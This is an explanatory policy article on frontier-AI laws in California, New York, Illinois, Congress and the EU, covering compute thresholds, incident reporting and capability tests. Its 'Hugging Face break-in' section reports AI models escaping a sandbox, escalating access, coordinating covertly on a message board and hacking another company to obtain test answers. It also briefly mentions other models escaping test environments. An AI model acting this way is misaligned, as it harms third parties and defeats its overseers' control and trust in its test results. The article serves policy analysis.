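New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also had a $100 million compute-cost test and covered distilled models. The amendments replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Unlike California's law, the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership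 and contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of running the disclosure system.

Illinois went further with an act, signed on July 6, 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

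| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Disclosure statement | No | At least every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

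All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states' penalties are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, while California can collect at most $1 million for a violation. The penalty clauses in New York and in the Illinois Senate's version cover only large developers, so they set no fine for a smaller developer that never publishes its report.

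None of these laws caps the risk a model may pose. A large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking its own rules. The developer can also weaken those rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied and whether its internal controls work, but the bill doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. A company could comply by following a weak framework, though it would have to publish that framework for customers, journalists and competitors to read.

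### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a national version. Their discussion draft of June 2, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), begins with a title on governing frontier AI and uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

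Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill was developed within the framework of the earlier draft. The office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* lists duties that vary with the developer's size: model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for the risk-management frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to choose their own than they do in California.

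The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), may also contain the outside standard that the state laws lack. It defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could not apply that test by checking paperwork alone, because someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and weigh it against the model's benefits.

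### Who can move the line?

Any fixed threshold will need revision as training methods improve and more companies can afford large training runs. The laws differ in who can revise it. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, without going through the full legislative process. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. The AI Act expressly lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

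By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. It invited public comments until June 1, 2026. The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that a definition covers it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could check the answer. Those criteria favour compute over tests of ability. The department must also follow any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

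An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Assembly committee lists the removal of that power among several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Removing it leaves the decision with elected legislators and protects companies from sudden extensions of the law. But if a more efficient training method produced dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations in March, the department's next required report might not arrive until the following January, and legislators would still have to pass a bill. New York and Illinois also rely on yearly reports that can recommend amendments, starting in 2028 and 2029.

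The federal proposals differ on the same question. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a separate bill under which the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would give its under secretary more freedom. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) mentions a power to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The official could therefore exempt companies from the law as large training runs became common, but would apparently have to ask Congress to act if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

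## What do compute thresholds miss, and what do they wrongly catch?

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed this in a post on X on December 4. Some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The state laws' definition of a frontier model therefore leaves out some models at the actual frontier.

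McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. California's count also includes both, so the two are comparable. "Most" still allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the smaller Claude Opus used less. Outsiders can only guess because AI companies usually keep these numbers secret. McCandlish accepted that disclosing even this much would somewhat weaken Anthropic's competitive position.

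Better algorithms, distillation from a stronger model, extra computation when answering, or specialized training data can make a model dangerous with less training compute than legislators expected. Lowering the threshold helps with only some of these.

### Better algorithms

Training methods keep improving, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of prediction error had halved about every eight months. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, 38 months before December 2026. If the trend continued, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2023 has fallen by a factor of about 27:

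2^(38/8) ≈ 27

10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

That is below even the EU's threshold, but the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months, which gives a factor of 7 to nearly 200.

Prediction error can also be a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI that companies use prediction error to pace their development. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower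 prediction error than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149.

A compute threshold accounts for reinforcement learning a little better than prediction error does, because it includes the operations used in that training. But it gives each one the same weight as an operation used to learn text prediction, and the two may add very different amounts of ability.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known early case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and she recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and using them alongside other measures of risk. No company had yet released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so she used smaller models as examples. One was Falcon 180B,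 a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

Hooker's paper is now mostly of historical interest, because McCandlish has provided a leading developer's own account of its current models, which she lacked. Compute still matters, as McCandlish also says. The richest companies use the better methods too, on larger training runs. In Nesov's hypothetical example, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make each operation three times as effective, so a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

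### Distillation

Distillation lets a small model pick up much of a larger one's ability by training on its answers. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described fine-tuning several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam after distillation. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%.

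Alibaba had trained the original Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.5 × 10^24 operations. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and it went through them twice, the fine-tuning took:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21

That adds less than 0.05% to the total. The finished model is far below both thresholds. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, would still leave the sum under 10^25.

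A distilled model is usually weaker than the teacher model it learns from, and if the teacher is above the threshold, its developer already has duties. So distillation matters less to a law about the most advanced models of the day than to a law about any model that could help build a weapon. California's legislators were mainly concerned with the most advanced models. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they describe risks from "the very most advanced" systems, but they also warn that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

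### Computation when the model answers

A finished model often performs better when it can write out more reasoning, or make many attempts and choose among them, even though its training compute stays the same. In September 2024, OpenAI reported its o1 model's results on the mathematics exam that DeepSeek later used. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts.

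All three results came from the same model, so the training compute was the same for each. The extra computation is also tiny compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model using 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^18 operations to write 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, which is one fifty-millionth of 10^26. A determined user can therefore get much more ability from a model than its developer saw in a test that used little computation, and the extra computation doesn't affect whether the model is above the threshold.

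A threshold on the compute used for answers would be hard to apply, because a popular chatbot uses enormous amounts on recipes and homework. It is more practical for developers to test models while letting them use a lot of compute to answer, and a training threshold can at least determine which developers must run those tests.

### Narrow models trained on dangerous data

A fairly small model can be very good at one potentially dangerous task. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. By the usual formula, its training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 2% of the state threshold. King and colleagues (2025) used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of their designs produced working viruses. Those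 viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers left out data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations would not cover Evo 2, and no lower threshold would either, because SB 53 covers only general-purpose models and Evo 2 handles only DNA. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, and Evo 2 used 22 times that amount. A threshold that low would also cover models that researchers use to study inherited disease. But the order required only reports, which are probably easier for a laboratory to handle than an audit.

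### What the thresholds wrongly catch

Over-inclusion has received less attention, partly because few companies could afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but that is changing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Such projections rest partly on estimates of secret training runs, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outsiders' estimates have been too high, at least for Anthropic.

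If Epoch's figure for 2030 is roughly right, most of those models will be far from the frontier. Unlike the EU, California has no procedure in its definition for a developer to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Grok 3 crossed the threshold in February 2025 and will remain a frontier model under California law no matter how far other models surpass it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing efficient new ones.

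A large model may also be put to harmless use. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, a law firm's summary of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, describes static thresholds as both too narrow and too broad. It contrasts a large model that a business uses only to analyse its data with a smaller model that helps someone design malware. The large-model example is less convincing for SB 53, because the law applies to developers, and a general-purpose model that one customer uses to analyse sales figures could help another customer do something harmful.

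So far, wrongly covering a model imposes little burden, at least on a developer with $500 million or less in revenue, whose duties in California are light. The burden would grow if California copied Illinois and required yearly audits.

A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, a worry that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* attributes to some observers. Suppose a company cut a planned run from 1.01 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25, a 2% reduction. Under a scaling law that Kaplan and others published in 2020, in which prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, the model's error would be only about 0.1% higher. Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute weakens a model, which is right for large cuts but not for one this small. There is no public evidence that any developer has trimmed a run to stay under a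 threshold. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

### Should the threshold be 10^25?

Anthropic supported SB 53 but called its 10^26 threshold a starting point, McCandlish says. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do and would have more models between the two thresholds.

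On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said this was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He argued that it would therefore impose the costs of rules for advanced systems on start-ups and independent developers, which have less money to absorb them, and help the big laboratories they compete with.

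A start-up could cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million in chip time, one of 10^25 costs about $11 million, which many investors would pay. But Anthropic's proposal, as McCandlish described it four days after Sacks spoke, is for large developers. If "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, as it does in SB 53, the start-ups Sacks had in mind would be exempt from the new duties. His objection applies better to the EU, which has used a 10^25 threshold without a revenue test from the beginning.

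A revenue threshold can also catch companies that are large for reasons other than AI. SB 53 counts all revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a carmaker or bank that trained a modest model for $11 million might have to publish the same kind of safety framework as OpenAI. Counting only AI revenue might avoid this, though companies could argue over which revenue to include.

Some critics suspect Anthropic's motives more generally. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a statement accusing the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". On the threshold, at least, that accusation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposal, which the company expects to bring more of its own models under the law. McCandlish's disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison with 10^27. If leading models can fall below 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 is much closer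 to the frontier than he suggested.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get a true measure, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, drawing on OpenAI's account, describes how the models got out.

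The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out of the sandbox. They gave themselves wider permissions and moved from computer to computer across OpenAI's research network until they found one connected to the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within the test.

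OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable model that it hadn't released. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, quotes a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face said a skilled human hacker could have used most of the same techniques, though much more slowly.

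METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies of the models had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI emphasizes their search for answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. California's law on catastrophic AI risk, by then in force for six months, did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state.

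### Which part of SB 53 failed?

People have given three explanations. McCandlish blames the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's summary of the post. OpenAI, in its later request for amendments, focuses on models still in training or evaluation. KQED points to the definition of a reportable incident. Readers can check each explanation against the text of SB 53.

Developers must report only incidents involving their frontier models, so the compute threshold could have mattered. But OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. McCandlish has said that Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' training figures, so his statement about Claude can't establish whether OpenAI's models were above the threshold.

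Coverage of unreleased models was not the main problem. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The incident reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already on the market. The law does have a gap for models partway through training, since a model may not count as a frontier model until its total compute passes 10^26 operations, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that this was the obstacle in July.

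The definition of a "critical safety incident" excluded the break-in, at least as the state reads it. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or removes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

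Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third. The second comes closer, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control. But that definition also requires a danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the incident has to cause harm of that kind, which breaking into a company's database did not.

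The fourth is arguable. The law excludes evaluations only in its clause on deception, and only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's description, which has the law expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A regulator could argue that agents that secretly coordinated on a message board were deceiving OpenAI, and that their success showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. California said the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

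The table shows what would have happened if legislators had changed one part of the law, assuming the state's reading of the rest.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | No, the break-in still would not be a reportable incident |
| Cover every model in training | No, for the same reason |
| Make a serious break-in at another company reportable | Yes, if a model involved used more than 10^26 operations |
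| Lower the threshold and make such break-ins reportable | Very probably |

An earlier California bill supports this diagnosis. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a test of training cost. But its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The break-in might well have met that definition. Newsom warned in his veto message that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. Pho reports that by September he was saying Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

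California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. But a lawsuit over a well-known incident can't replace a reporting duty, which is most useful for incidents that officials would otherwise never hear about. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence for later legislation. It urges California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and by that standard, missing the break-in was a serious failure.

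### What OpenAI and California want to change

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to it. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, in which a model could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

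This proposal would change the right part of the law, since it describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it fits other incidents less well. KQED reports that OpenAI had recently paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A regulator would surely want to know about that escape, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have to report it unless the model also threatened somebody's confidential data. A company could avoid the reporting duty because its model happened to do nothing harmful after escaping.

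Newsom ordered his own review on September 18. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, describes the order as directing state agencies to develop safety rules. Four outside experts advised the state's Government Operations Agency: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced their recommendations on November 18:

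- The state, not the companies, would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

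More incident reporting addresses the part of SB 53 that failed in July, and testing during training addresses the concern in OpenAI's request. The effect on the compute threshold is less clear, because the announcement describes the minimum standards as applying to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that means the standards would apply regardless of training compute, and a two-person firm selling a recipe chatbot would need to know them. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against that rule than against Anthropic's. Legislators would presumably need a way to distinguish the recipe chatbot from a model that can hack into a company's systems, and compute is the obvious candidate for an initial filter.

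None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on that month's recommendations, according to Hashim and colleagues. The California Department of Technology's separate advice on SB 53's definitions is due by January 1.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter, not as a measure of danger, so many of these criticisms don't undermine their defence of compute thresholds. On that view, it doesn't matter much that Grok 3 is no longer impressive or that some large model only analyses sales figures, because someone will examine the model and impose few duties if they find little to worry about.

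The Hugging Face case mostly supports this defence. As far as anyone can tell, the law failed at a later step, because its definition of an incident was too narrow to include a cyberattack by an escaped AI. That definition would still have excluded the break-in even if a perfect measure of danger had replaced the compute threshold.

But a first filter has to catch nearly every model that deserves a closer look, even if it also catches many that don't, because nobody is obliged to examine the models it misses. On McCandlish's figures, the 10^26 threshold missed most of a leading company's models for the year, including some that advanced the frontier. The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter therefore supports a lower threshold than the states chose, with light duties for models that turn out to be harmless. This defence is much weaker for narrow biological models and small distilled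 ones, because any compute threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a great many others.

SB 53 also applies its compute threshold to each model separately, even after a company has qualified as a frontier developer. It only encourages such a company to report incidents involving models below the threshold. An earlier version of the bill apparently covered those models too, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. The final act still protects whistleblowers on a frontier developer's safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, however little compute went into them.

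After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If those models were among the ones trained with less than 10^26 operations, California could not have required Anthropic to report the incidents, even under the broader incident definition that OpenAI now supports.

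## Can the legal trigger be a test of what a model can do?

Training compute is a proxy for ability, but developers and governments can also test for dangerous abilities directly, and a law could use the results as its trigger. Unlike a compute threshold, such a trigger would apply to a model that can help a novice make a pathogen whether the model took 10^24 operations to train or 10^27. A lot depends on how good the tests are and on what the law does to a company whose model triggers it.

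### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The tester starts by choosing a harm and working out who might cause it and how. The harm must be more specific than "cyberattacks" to be testable. For example, the UK AI Security Institute built a test of whether an AI agent can take over a company's network without human help.

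Testers can't responsibly let a model attack a real company, so they write tasks that stand in for the harm. The institute built a simulated corporate network and divided the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. In March 2026 it reported results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

The tester then tries to get the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. This usually means giving the model tools, time and good instructions, and switching off its refusals. OpenAI had turned off its models' filters for this reason in July, when the models broke into Hugging Face. The institute also varied how much text the models could read and write during an attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the tester.

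A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. At the lower limit, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single attempt by any model reached 22 steps. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about six for the part completed in that attempt. This is a fairly weak human baseline because the institute did not time experts doing the task.

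Finally, someone has to decide which score is too high, because the test can't determine that. An attacker can run an agent a hundred times and may need only one success, so there is reason to set the threshold low. The argument for a higher threshold is that the imitation network had no defenders watching for intruders, and success there may not carry over to a well-guarded company. The question became more pressing in April, when the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

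### Two biology tests that disagree

Biology is harder to test, because a tester can't ask anyone to make a dangerous virus. One substitute is an exam such as the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virus laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test.

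The exam measures what a model knows, but the fear is that a model could help an untrained person do the work. Active Site, a research organization, tested this more directly in a randomized trial reported in February 2026. It had 153 novices perform harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

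Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole process, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

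The leading models of 2025 would probably have triggered a law based on the exam but not one based on the trial. The trial measures something closer to the harm, but it is far slower and more expensive. It took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results came out, developers had released stronger models that might have helped the participants more.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank ways of estimating a model's ability by faithfulness and cost. Training compute is the cheapest and crudest, general benchmarks come next, and dangerous-capability evaluations are the most faithful and most expensive. They would let compute set "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run could put a model in a stricter class, but a small one could not rule that out. The two biology tests suggest that the same trade-off exists among dangerous-capability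 evaluations.

### When ability brings a model under the law

The EU's AI Act already lets a judgment about ability decide whether its strictest rules for models apply. Under Article 51, training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider:

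- the model's size, the amount and quality of its training data, and its training compute;
- what it takes in and produces, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously it works, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- how many businesses and other users it has.

Under the last item, popularity counts in favour of designating a model, regardless of its ability. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

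Designation could cover some models that a compute threshold misses. For example, the distilled Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek's R1 took only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. The Commission could designate a model trained with that little compute if it performed well enough. It probably couldn't designate Evo 2, the DNA model, because the class includes only general-purpose models, even though the annex mentions biological sequences.

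Someone first has to notice that a model is capable enough to qualify, though. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model can work out that it must notify the Commission. A developer below that threshold arguably must do so too if it knows that its model matches the most advanced ones, but it has little reason to check. The Commission or the scientific panel would often have to find the model themselves, probably after its release. A developer whose model is designated can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no sooner than six months after the decision.

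### When the law already applies and requires a test

Most laws on powerful models instead select developers by compute and then require them to test their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the chapter defines risk levels by what its models can do, tests which level a model has reached, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

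California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. The Carnegie Endowment report on the law by Singer, Ziosi and others calls this approach "trust but verify", because companies hold most of the expertise but government bodies check their claims. A 2025 Senate bill would have given the testing itself to the federal government. Legisletter's summary of that bill, *S. 2938*, describes a programme that would test specifically for artificial superintelligence, which it defines by abilities such as working autonomously for long periods and matching people in most kinds of thinking.

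The thresholds companies use come from their own safety frameworks. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of ability that call for stronger security and tighter controls on release. Google DeepMind calls these "critical capability levels". In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI rates an ability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

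Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a threshold works in practice. The company had asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards without having concluded that it had.

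That was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous result, and the company had relatively little to lose if it was wrong. The same ambiguity would be more awkward under a statute. Lawyers would ask whether the law covers a model that *might* have crossed a capability threshold, and a company that stood to lose from the answer would be less inclined to resolve the doubt in the public's favor.

Company thresholds have some legal force in California, but a company can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it already had adequate safeguards.

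A poor test also does less damage as a legal duty than as the trigger for the law. Suppose a developer that already has duties runs a weak biology test and reports a low score. The regulator still has the report, and can ask how the developer ran the test and require it to disclose serious incidents. If the score instead decides whether the law applies, a low score puts the developer outside the regulator's oversight. The developer then has more reason to keep the test weak than it would if the law covered it either way.

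### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the definition covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so.

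A separate pause on "advanced" AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors based the pause on compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

The bill's most unusual part is a ban on systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defines this as any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for internal use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Reason together describe the traits below. The right-hand column lists the questions a tester would have to answer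 before anyone could apply them.

| Trait | What a tester would need to know |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | How much acceleration is great, and compared with when? |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | How good are the defences, and how many attempts does the model get? |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Uplift for a novice or an expert, and over what other sources of help? |
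| Deceiving humans | Does bluffing in a card game count? |
| Modifying its own functions | Does saving notes that change its later behaviour count? |

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the list would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both capabilities are on the list. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. People could argue over whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that can *automate* research, and "greatly" does not modify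 "automate".

Reason's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is weaker, because the same is true of every capability trigger and of speed limits. The list's problem is closer to that of Montana's old speed law, which left drivers to guess the limit. The list includes "deceiving humans" but doesn't say how much deception is too much. The possible penalty is also far heavier than the ticket a Montana driver risked. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violations of the bill could in some cases carry up to 20 years in prison.

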